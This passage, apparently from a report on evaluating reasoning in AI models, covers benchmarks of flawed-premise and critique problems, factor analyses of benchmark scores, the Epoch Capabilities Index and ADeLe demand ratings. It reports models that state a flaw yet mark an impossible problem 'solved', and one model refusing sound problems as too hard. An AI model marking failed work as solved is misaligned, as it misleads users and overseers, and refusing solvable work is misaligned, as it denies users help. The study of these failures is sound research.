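Other benchmarks contain problems that nobody can solve as stated. For example:

*A rectangular garden is 6 metres long and 4 metres wide. The fence around its edge is 26 metres long. What does the fence cost at £10 a metre?*

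The edge of this garden measures 20 metres, so the fence cannot be 26 metres long. A model that answers £260 either did not check the length or left the discrepancy out of its answer.

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,200 flawed mathematics problems, each with a sound version and a version that tells the model to check for errors. Without that instruction, DeepSeek-V3 did best, pointing out 40.5 per cent of the flaws. OpenAI's o4-mini pointed out 4.0 per cent without the instruction and 74.2 per cent with it. Models had to identify the actual flaw, so general suspicion cannot explain the higher scores with the instruction. Most of o4-mini's failures without the instruction therefore reflect its tendencies rather than its abilities. The benchmark's four measures do not count objections to sound problems, so they do not show whether the instruction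 also causes false alarms.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, count these too. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The two versions in a pair differ in one fact, which makes one of them physically impossible, and two independent methods checked every answer. Models could report a problem as "solved" or "cannot solve". A separate set of 25 sound problems measured ordinary solving:

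| Model | Sound problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 |

Across all 14 models, those that solved more sound problems also tended to reject more impossible ones (rank correlation 0.70). But GPT-5.5 rejected four times as many impossible problems as Opus 4.8 despite solving fewer sound ones. gpt-oss-120b also rejected 14 sound problems, each time on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its 10 correct rejections of impossible problems are not evidence of critical thinking.

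Three recent Claude models missed 12 impossible problems in total. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as solved. An engineer reading the whole reply would see the warning, but software reading only the status would not. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect, Opus 4.8's rejections rose from 9 to 30, but it solved only 19 of the 30 sound problems, down from 24.

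Rejection rates were also unstable. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three runs, then only 12 when given the same prompt about a day later. Yang and Wang cannot tell whether the provider had changed the model or its results vary that much, but in either case a single run is weak evidence about this ability.

Training a model to solve problems can make it worse at handling problems with missing premises. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores models on 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises. It gives the most credit for asking for the missing fact, less for giving an answer that depends on it, and less still for declining to answer. Training the small model Qwen3-8B only to reach correct answers on complete problems raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 84 to 94 per cent but lowered its missing-premise score from 23 to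 9. Training that also rewarded it for saying "I don't know" raised the missing-premise score to 49, with 88 per cent accuracy on GSM8K.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that those trained mainly to follow instructions almost never recognised contradictory premises, even though they had little trouble with long chains of deduction.

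BullshitBench, described on the website of Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, has 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Across 88 combinations of model and settings, models clearly objected to between 2 and 91 per cent of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate. The benchmark has no sensible questions, so a model that objected to everything would score 100 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges. Both problems make the ranking hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to fully explain such a wide range.

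### Finding the error in a solution

Critique benchmarks present a worked solution and ask where it first goes wrong:

*A £80 coat becomes 25 per cent cheaper, then 25 per cent dearer. Step 1: the price falls by £20 to £60. Step 2: it rises by £20. Step 3: the coat costs £80 again.*

The error is in step 2, because 25 per cent of £60 is £15. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces the instructions for two such benchmarks, ProcessBench and BIG-Bench-Mistake. Both tell the model to answer −1 if there is no error, so they can include correct solutions as controls. Controls are useful here because a model that guesses among the three steps and "no error" would be right a quarter of the time.

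A model can also identify the faulty step for the wrong reason. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a handshake problem in which a model correctly chose step 2 but then gave the answer as 22, when it should have been 12. The researchers therefore required both the right step and a valid correction. In the coat problem, the model would also have to reach £75.

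A model's score can also depend on whose work it checks. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) compared how well models criticised their own reasoning and that of other models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36 per cent lower on its own reasoning, and two other models also did worse on theirs. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. But the comparison shows that a good score on other models' mistakes cannot replace a test of self-regulation, the Delphi panel's term for checking one's own thinking.

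### Problem solving and Humanity's Last Exam

Google DeepMind's framework cites Humanity's Last Exam as a benchmark of problem solving. Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected about 2,500 difficult questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. These two invented questions have the same form but are much easier:

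*Which nerve supplies the stapedius muscle in the ear?*

*In how many ways can dominoes cover a 3-by-8 board?*

The first question, about the facial nerve, requires knowledge and almost no problem solving. Someone who has never seen the second question can work out the answer, 153, by finding how the number of arrangements grows with the size of the board. But 3, 11, 41, 153 is a published sequence, so a model may recall the answer instead of working it out.

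The exam's makers kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong. This made the exam hard, but it could not separate difficult reasoning from obscure facts, because models fail on both. The best score in the original paper was 8 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a large improvement, though a system with tools may be able to look up facts that earlier models had to remember.

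The total score does not show how much of the exam tests knowledge. An evaluator could measure this by asking each question twice, once as written and once with the specialist facts supplied. If a system's score rose from 40 to 70 per cent, missing knowledge would explain about 30 of the 60 points it first lost, and reasoning errors, misreading or faulty answer keys would explain the rest. Yang and Wang cite an audit that revised almost half of the exam's items, so some keys may well be faulty. The exam's makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on this set, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

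Even with perfect keys, the exam would not test adaptive problem solving, because each question states the whole problem at the start.

The sound mechanics problems come closer to testing what models do when a routine method fails. Yang and Wang first gave 13 models 52 standard problems, and 11 of the models solved at least 45. They then wrote 25 problems on which textbook shortcuts give wrong answers (see the table above). Scores on these ranged from 0 to 25, and models in the middle of the ranking failed mostly by using the shortcuts. Success on standard problems was therefore a weak predictor of success on problems that only looked standard. Yang and Wang chose the harder problem types partly because Claude Sonnet 5 failed at them, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

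Averages can also hide unevenness within a subject. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) mention a model that scored 54 per cent on a mathematics benchmark overall but between 27 and 74 per cent on individual topics. To find gaps in the benchmarks themselves, they used a tool that divides a model's internal activity into thousands of labelled concepts, and measured which concepts the items of ten benchmarks activated. Football was among the most common themes. Concepts related to an AI's own instructions, or to discussing what a user has written, were among the rarest, which suggests that the benchmarks seldom involve such situations. These results are weaker evidence about which abilities the benchmarks require, because the labels mostly describe a text's topic rather than what a reader must do with it.

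### One missing-premise item and its controls

A single item shows how many things can affect a score:

*A bakery starts baking at 6 a.m. Each batch takes 40 minutes, and the next starts at once. How many loaves has it baked by 10 a.m.?*

Four hours is enough for six batches, but the text does not give the number of loaves in a batch. A good reply points this out, and might add that the answer is six times that number.

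A model may also object because it objects to most questions, because it distrusts any vague statement, or because it cannot do the arithmetic. If it gives a number instead, it may have misread "loaves" as "batches" and answered 6. It may know that ovens like this often hold 20 loaves and have silently filled in the figure. Or it may have noticed the gap and answered anyway, because its training rewarded definite answers. Changing one thing at a time separates most of these explanations:

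| Version | Correct response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The batch size is missing | Any of several causes |
| Adds "Each batch is 20 loaves" | 120 | Poor reading or arithmetic, or a habit of objecting |
| Adds the batch size and "A café buys some of the loaves" | 120 | Objecting to vague details that do not matter |
| Adds "Each batch is a baker's dozen" | 78 | Not knowing that a baker's dozen is 13 |
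| Original text, but asks how many batches | 6 | Poor reading, or objecting to a gap that does not matter |
| Original text, but asks whether it gives enough information | No, the batch size is missing | Inability to find the gap |
| Adds the batch size and asks whether the text gives enough information | Yes | Saying "no" whenever someone asks |

Suppose a model answers 120 to the original version. If it identifies the missing batch size when asked whether the text gives enough information, it can detect the gap but tends to answer anyway. If it answers that nothing is missing, yet solves the complete version, it probably failed to detect the gap. The baker's dozen version tests for the opposite mistake, in which a model objects that information is missing because it lacks a fact that the question assumes.

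Scoring the versions together also prevents a model from passing by objecting to every problem. A model that objects at random with probability p passes the original with probability p, but it passes both the original and the complete version with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25 per cent. It passes the original and all four versions that have a numerical answer with probability p(1 − p)⁴, which is at most about 8 per cent.

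Simpler controls leave some of these explanations open. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on a user's own device. The model answered 69.1 per cent of 110 questions with false premises as if the premises were sound. It refused only 0.7 per cent of 150 answerable questions, so blanket caution does not explain its occasional objections to false premises. The paper concludes that the model failed to recognise which questions it should not answer, but the model could also have recognised them and answered anyway. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) found that reasoning models often noticed a missing premise early but hesitated to act on it, which makes the second explanation a serious possibility, at least for such models.

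An evaluator would need many such sets, with new stories and gaps in different places, and would need to run each set more than once. Each version should go into a separate conversation so that seeing one does not help the model answer another. Passing all of them would be good evidence that a model detects missing numbers in short calculations, but weaker evidence that it detects a missing control group in a medical study, because that requires knowing what a sound study contains.

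### Ranking systems without a theory of the ability

Many benchmark makers can reply that they never needed an agreed definition of critical thinking. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen et al., 2025) classifies 283 benchmarks and describes them as tools for comparing models, finding bottlenecks and guiding development. If two systems attempt the same items under the same conditions, the one with the higher score did better on those items, however "reasoning" is defined. People used thermometers to compare temperatures long before physicists agreed on what heat was. Benchmark results can also help researchers improve the definition, and a field that waited for agreement would not have those results.

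This is a good reason to keep such benchmarks, and the rise from 8 to 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam is informative even though nobody knows exactly what mixture of abilities the exam measures. Even without a theory, though, ranking models requires statistics, and only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any. If a model solves 23 of Yang and Wang's 25 sound problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate is 75 to 98 per cent, so the test cannot rank the seven models that solved 22 or more.

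A ranking also applies only to the test items that produced it. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 at solving the mechanics problems but does much worse at rejecting impossible ones, so either model could be called "better at reasoning". The same training made Qwen3-8B better at school mathematics and worse at noticing missing premises. Someone choosing a system for a task that neither benchmark covers therefore needs at least a rough idea of what the task requires.

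## Statistical studies of scores across many models

Researchers can also look for abilities without first agreeing on definitions, by finding which test scores rise and fall together across many models. The number of factors they have reported for language models since 2023 ranges from one to five, largely because they used different models, tests and methods.

### How factor analysis works

The simplest version assumes that a single unobserved factor affects every test:

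score = loading × factor + remainder

Researchers standardise the scores so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A test's loading is then its correlation with the factor. The remainder is everything specific to that test, including measurement error, and researchers assume that the remainders of different tests are unrelated. Two tests can then correlate only through the factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

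If four tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the model predicts these correlations:

| | Test 2 (0.7) | Test 3 (0.6) | Test 4 (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 (0.7) | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 (0.6) | | | 0.30 |

Researchers see only the correlations and have to infer the loadings from them. From the first three tests, the squared loading of test 1 is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so its loading is 0.8. But most sets of three positive correlations can be matched by some set of loadings, so three tests can rarely show that the model is wrong. A fourth test can, because if there is only one factor, splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the same product for every split. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. If tests 3 and 4 correlated at 0.60 instead of 0.30, one factor would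 not fit, and researchers would add a second factor shared by those two tests.

Researchers often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They generate random data for the same number of models and tests, and keep only the factors that explain more variance than the factors in the random data. Many sets of loadings fit the data equally well, so researchers then "rotate" the factors to find a set in which each test loads mainly on one factor. Finally, they name each factor after the tests that load on it, which is a matter of interpretation.

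Some of the studies below use a related method, principal component analysis, which combines the scores into weighted sums, called components, that capture as much of the variance as possible. Unlike factor analysis, it does not separate out measurement error, so the percentages of variance from the two methods are not strictly comparable. Neither method shows what happens inside any one model, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

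### Three factors in early models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao et al., 2023) analysed 29 models, most from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors explained 82 per cent of the variance. The researchers labelled these factors comprehension (33 per cent), language modelling, meaning predicting the next word (31 per cent), and reasoning (17 per cent).

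The three-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few AI models. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, also produced three factors.

The reasoning factor is harder to accept than the other two. School mathematics problems loaded on it at 0.96, as expected, but BBQ, the test of social bias, loaded at 1.01, and toxic comment classification loaded at 0.83. Questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, loaded at only 0.46, and the Bayesian analysis did not assign them to any factor. The two tasks meant to test deduction also loaded weakly.

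Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model needs to reason to avoid the tempting wrong answers in BBQ. Another explanation is that their reasoning factor may largely describe whatever set two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT apart from other models in 2022. In their results, those two scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the factor, while the next model scored 1.04 and most scored below zero. The two account for about 78 per cent of the variation in reasoning scores.

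There is better evidence that language modelling is separate from the other abilities. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, correlated at −0.50 with the language modelling factor and at +0.44 with the reasoning factor, and a single general ability could not produce both correlations.

### A general factor in 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They started with 3,862 and removed near copies and unavailable models. Scores on 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities.

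Ilić and Gignac expected four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: reasoning about new problems, knowledge of particular subjects, reading and writing, and mathematics. That model failed because it gave some quantities a negative variance, which is impossible. After trying alternatives, they settled on a general factor that explained 65.6 per cent of the variance, plus a narrower one for knowledge and reading. This model fitted acceptably only after they allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. They added the third pair because the data suggested it, so the model needs checking on new data.

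The study found no separate reasoning factor, but this is weak evidence that reasoning is not a separate ability, because the study had few good tests of it. Of its three reasoning tests, one asked for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and the other two consisted of mathematics problems.

The mathematics results are also odd, because the lowest correlation among all 12 tests, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics test. Correcting for the reliability of the two sets (0.74 and 0.87) raises it only to about 0.44. Yet scores in European history correlated at 0.94 with scores in law, ethics and philosophy. If the tests measured the abilities they were assigned to, the two sets of elementary mathematics questions should correlate more strongly than they do.

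Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the general factor is intelligence or "achievement", meaning expertise a model gained from its training material. The difference matters for unforeseen tasks because achievement may not extend to material unlike what the model was trained on.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, wanted to forecast scores more than to explain them. They applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families, such as Llama 2, whose models differ in size. The first component captured nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together captured about 97 per cent. They interpreted the three components, in order, as general capability, reasoning (mainly mathematics and coding) and programming.

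Within each family, these components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training:

capability = a × log(computing power) + b

The values of a and b differ between model families, because some developers get more capability from the same computing power. Ruan and colleagues call the method "observational" because it uses existing models instead of training new ones.

Ruan and colleagues then used the components to predict performance on other tasks, including some where ability had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, such as unscrambling words. For most of these forecasts, they fitted a curve to 47 smaller models and used it to predict the results of 30 larger ones. Predictions based on the components were much more accurate than those based on computing power alone. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models,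 including the far larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions matched the results well, which is strong evidence because they could not have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist.

Their forecasts for agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, are less well supported. They predicted GPT-4's results from those of weaker models, but the test set had only two models for one agent benchmark and one for the other.

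Researchers need weaker models' results on a task to fit the curve for any of these forecasts. The method can therefore predict how a new model will do on a task that weaker models have already tried, but it can't predict performance on new tasks.

### One large component and "Claudiness"

All of these models are now obsolete, but later studies of newer models also found a dominant factor. In a 2025 study for the research group Epoch AI, Greg Burnham analysed benchmarks created since 2023. According to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variance, and the second was barely larger than expected from noise. Models that scored high on the second component tended to do well at using a computer and doing simulated office work, but poorly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all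 versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines success on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. But in a deep world, a high general score is a good reason to expect success on a new kind of task, while in a contingent world it is a good reason only if the developer has trained the model on something similar.

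Burnham regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would use an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. A strong correlation between that benchmark and the first component would favour the deep explanation. But Burnham points out that outsiders don't know what developers trained for, so they can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual.

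Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. They then gave 10 models three tests that psychologists use on people. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker chooses a figure to complete a pattern. Scores on the picture version correlated at 0.09 with average scores on the general benchmarks, but at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles.

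This pattern may reflect an ability that ordinary benchmarks do not measure, that of solving new problems. It may instead reflect visual ability, since both tests use visual patterns and the models generally did worse with images than with text. The correlation of 0.87 comes from only six models, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99.

Another of the three, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, comes close to testing adaptive problem solving. The player must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning after several correct answers in a row. Scores on a hard text version had a correlation of 0.24 with scores on a test of switching between tasks. With ten models, this cannot be distinguished from no correlation, so it is not evidence that the two tests measure the same flexibility.

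### Why the answers differ

The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results to samples of models and tests that do not meet the conditions factor analysis requires.

Factor analysis explains differences between models, so it cannot detect an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. If every model understands English grammar perfectly, they all get the same score on a grammar test, and those scores don't correlate with scores on any other test, even though every other test requires grammar. Factors can also disappear as the technology changes. In 2022, scores differed widely because some models had learned to follow instructions and others had not, but nearly all widely used models can now do so.

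A wide range of models raises the correlations. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.73 in a mixed sample. If researchers chose only models whose scores on one test were half as widely spread, the expected correlation would be

0.73 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.73² + 0.73² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.47

Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, so the category made little difference. But Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that including models released years apart inflates these figures, because such models differ on almost any task. The correlations would probably be lower among this year's leading models.

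The results also depend on which tests a study includes, because the analysis can identify a factor only if several tests share it. If a study has ten mathematics tests and one test of critical thinking, the analysis treats any variation specific to critical thinking like measurement error.

### Model size as a rival explanation

Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, which can make unrelated abilities look like one. Suppose that judging arguments and rotating shapes each correlate at 0.9 with model size and are otherwise unrelated. They will then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A researcher who did not know the models' sizes would find a strong general factor that reflected only model size.

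The same figures would appear if size produced a real general ability that improved both skills. Removing the effect of size would then remove the effect of that ability too. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train a model to judge arguments without changing its size, and check whether it also got better at rotating shapes.

Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice puzzles, using a statistical model that included size as a variable. The models ranged from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns allowed for model size on each task, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks but not most of it.

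Kearns's "structured capabilities model" has two steps:

ability = weight × log(size) + remainder

score = sum of (loading × ability) + error

The first step comes from research on scaling, and the second is ordinary factor analysis with five abilities. Kearns also converted the scores to a logistic scale, which allows for guessing and for the 100 per cent limit on accuracy. Kearns then compared the fit of four versions, with and without each change.

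All four versions fitted acceptably. Converting the scores clearly improved the fit. Adding model size made the fit slightly worse on the usual measures, with one measure of error rising from 0.062 to 0.068. But it improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). The versions with size had an extra piece of information about every model, so this improvement mainly shows that size helps to predict scores, which researchers already knew.

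Without either change, one dominant factor explained 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. With both, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that a general factor like the one Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a stand-in for size. The results do not support this conclusion well, because converting the scores alone was enough to replace the dominant factor with three main ones, which explained 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The comparison shows that a general factor can depend on the scale used for the scores, but not that this one was merely size.

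Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimating the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the omitted task to work out how it depended on those abilities, then predicted the top 20 per cent. The table gives the average squared error on the logistic scale. The second column excludes one task about reconstructing a sequence of events, on which every method did badly.

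| Method | All 19 tasks | Without that task |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Ruan and colleagues' components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

Both ways of estimating abilities did clearly better than size alone. The structured model did better than the components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70 per cent of its average advantage came from one task, about event sequences. Kearns's evidence therefore supports using estimated abilities more strongly than it supports using the structured model. The tasks also shared a source and format, and the method still needed weaker models' scores on the omitted task.

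### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension captures most differences between models, a single number can summarise them. Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

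C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. In their data, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and α = 2, GPT-5 should therefore score 50 per cent and GPT-4 about 11 per cent.

The main advantage is that two models can be compared even if they have not been tested on the same benchmarks. An old model and a new one can be linked through a middling model that shares an easy benchmark with the old one and a hard benchmark with the new one. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, to estimate the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks together. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. Users can then forecast a model's score on a benchmark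 it has not been tested on, provided enough other models have been.

Ho and colleagues checked the scale against the "time horizon", which is how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability on the scale explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Combining many tests evidently removes some of the noise and quirks of individual benchmarks.

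Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully describes what a model can do. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its estimated capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on an image-based benchmark. Adding coding benchmarks to the index would therefore probably raise Claude's position even if no model had changed. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves also effectively doubles its weight, even though the questions stay the same.

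The estimates also depend on which models are tested. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think this leads their method to overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are. Adding a new generation of models could change the estimates. Rating the demands of each item directly is one way to place it on the scale without depending on which models were tested.

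The distances between scores also depend on assumptions. Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit by reference to one benchmark, WinoGrande, which is as harmless as choosing Celsius or Fahrenheit. But treating equal steps on the scale as equal gains relies on the S-shaped curve in the formula. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The index is therefore more trustworthy for ranking models than for judging how much better one is than another.

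Including people also causes a problem, because no single difficulty value can be right for both humans and AI when a benchmark is trivial for humans and hard for AI. *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* describes an attempt to address this by replacing the single dimension with four skills. Evaluators would still have to validate each skill before treating it as an ability.

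### Whether any factor deserves the name

No study described here has isolated a factor that can justifiably be called critical thinking or problem solving. Several different tests of the ability would have to load strongly on such a factor, and tests of other things would have to load on it more weakly. The factor would also have to predict results on a new test of the same ability.

Kearns's second factor comes closest to critical thinking. It loads on causal judgement and, only moderately, on logical deduction and recognising formal fallacies. But it also loads strongly on detecting sarcasm, so it may reflect a general feel for language. The third factor loads on puzzles that require keeping track of several steps, such as who holds which object after a series of swaps. This is part of problem solving, but all the information is given at the start and doesn't change while the model works.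 The "reasoning" component that Ruan and colleagues describe is mostly mathematics and coding.

None of the studies had a good set of critical thinking tests, such as asking useful questions about an argument, noticing that a problem lacks a premise and finding the error in someone else's solution. Their failure to find a separate critical thinking factor therefore does not show that the ability is missing. Yang and Wang's mechanics problems give some reason to look for one, because models that were good at solving the problems were not always good at rejecting impossible ones.

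A suitable study would give many models of similar size and age several critical thinking tests in different formats, along with tests of knowledge and mathematics. Suppose two of the critical thinking tests each load on the general factor at 0.8. That factor alone would make their scores correlate at 0.64. If they actually correlated at 0.75, the correlation left after removing the general factor would be (0.75 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.31. A remaining correlation between just two tests could come from a shared question format. If one appeared between all the critical thinking tests, but not between those tests and the mathematics tests, researchers would have their first good statistical evidence of a distinct critical thinking ability in AI.

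## Rating what each test item demands

Factor analysis can miss an ability that a study barely tests, and forecasts based on factors need other models' results on the new task. Evaluators can avoid both problems by starting from the test items. They choose a list of abilities, rate how much of each ability every item requires, and find the level of demand at which a particular model begins to fail. They can then forecast how that model will do on a new task just by rating the task.

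ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a detailed attempt to rate what each test item demands. Lexin Zhou and colleagues described it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a March 2025 preprint, and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026.

### Eighteen scales and one rater

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven describe cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five describe kinds of knowledge. The other two describe features that make an item harder without requiring any particular ability. "Atypicality" is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. "Volume" reflects how long a competent person would need, and most steps up the scale multiply that time by about ten. Zhou and colleagues also calculate the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75 per cent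 for a question with four options.

Each item is rated on each scale from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high or beyond). A rubric describes each level and gives three examples of it. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, reproduces some examples for spatial and physical reasoning. Copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 run from elementary school to graduate study.

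Zhou and colleagues wanted a given level to be about equally demanding on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve an item at level l, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They based the rule on education statistics and extended it to the other scales by judgement. The rule looks too steep in places, since presumably far more than one adult in 100 can answer a typical high-school question.

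They collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each item and scale, they gave GPT-4o the rubric and the item and told it to reason step by step, then give a whole-number rating from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings, far more than they could have collected from people.

### Where critical thinking and problem solving fit

Three of the scales belong to a broad ability called "metacognition and critical thinking". *ADeLe v1.0*, the project's website from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, defines them. "Identifying relevant information" means recognising what helps to solve the task. "Calibrating knowns and unknowns" means recognising the limits of one's knowledge. "Critical thinking processes" is the ability to "monitor or regulate multiple thought processes to answer the question effectively", with demands ranging from simple recall to high-level critical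 thinking.

This definition, like the OECD's scale, is closer to self-regulation than to judging other people's arguments. The two people who wrote that scale also worked on ADeLe. GPT-4o and the human raters both placed one geometry problem at level 2 for critical thinking processes. Someone cuts a rectangle of width x and length y into four smaller rectangles, with one horizontal and one vertical cut, and their perimeters add up to 24. The solver has to find x + y. The four perimeters together equal 4(x + y), so the answer is 6. The solver has to notice that finding x and y separately is unnecessary, but there is no claim or argument to assess.

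In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues also rated several well-known benchmarks, which gives a sense of the levels:

| Typical level on the three metacognition scales | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| About 1 | SVAMP, short arithmetic problems for schoolchildren |
| 2 to 3 | MATH500, mathematics problems that need a choice of method |
| 3 to 4 | BIG-Bench Extra Hard, long and unusual puzzles |
| About 4 | The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs |

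High ratings for critical thinking are rare in the ADeLe collection. GPT-4o gave a 5 for critical thinking processes to only 111 of the 16,108 items, compared with 1,390 that got a 5 for knowledge of applied sciences. The items closest to the Delphi panel's idea of evaluation are probably the 470 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, many of which ask for an assumption or flaw in a short argument.

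ADeLe has no separate scale for problem solving. Its definition of logical reasoning includes applying rules and procedures to solve problems, and other parts of problem solving fall under abstraction and identifying relevant information. In effect, a system solves a problem if it meets all of the problem's demands together, much as in DeepMind's framework. Evaluators can therefore identify which demand caused a failure. But a system may have every ability a problem requires and still combine them badly, and no scale covers planning or adapting when the situation changes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their items require dynamic interaction or adaptive decisions, so ADeLe provides little evidence about adaptive problem solving.

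### From ratings to an ability score

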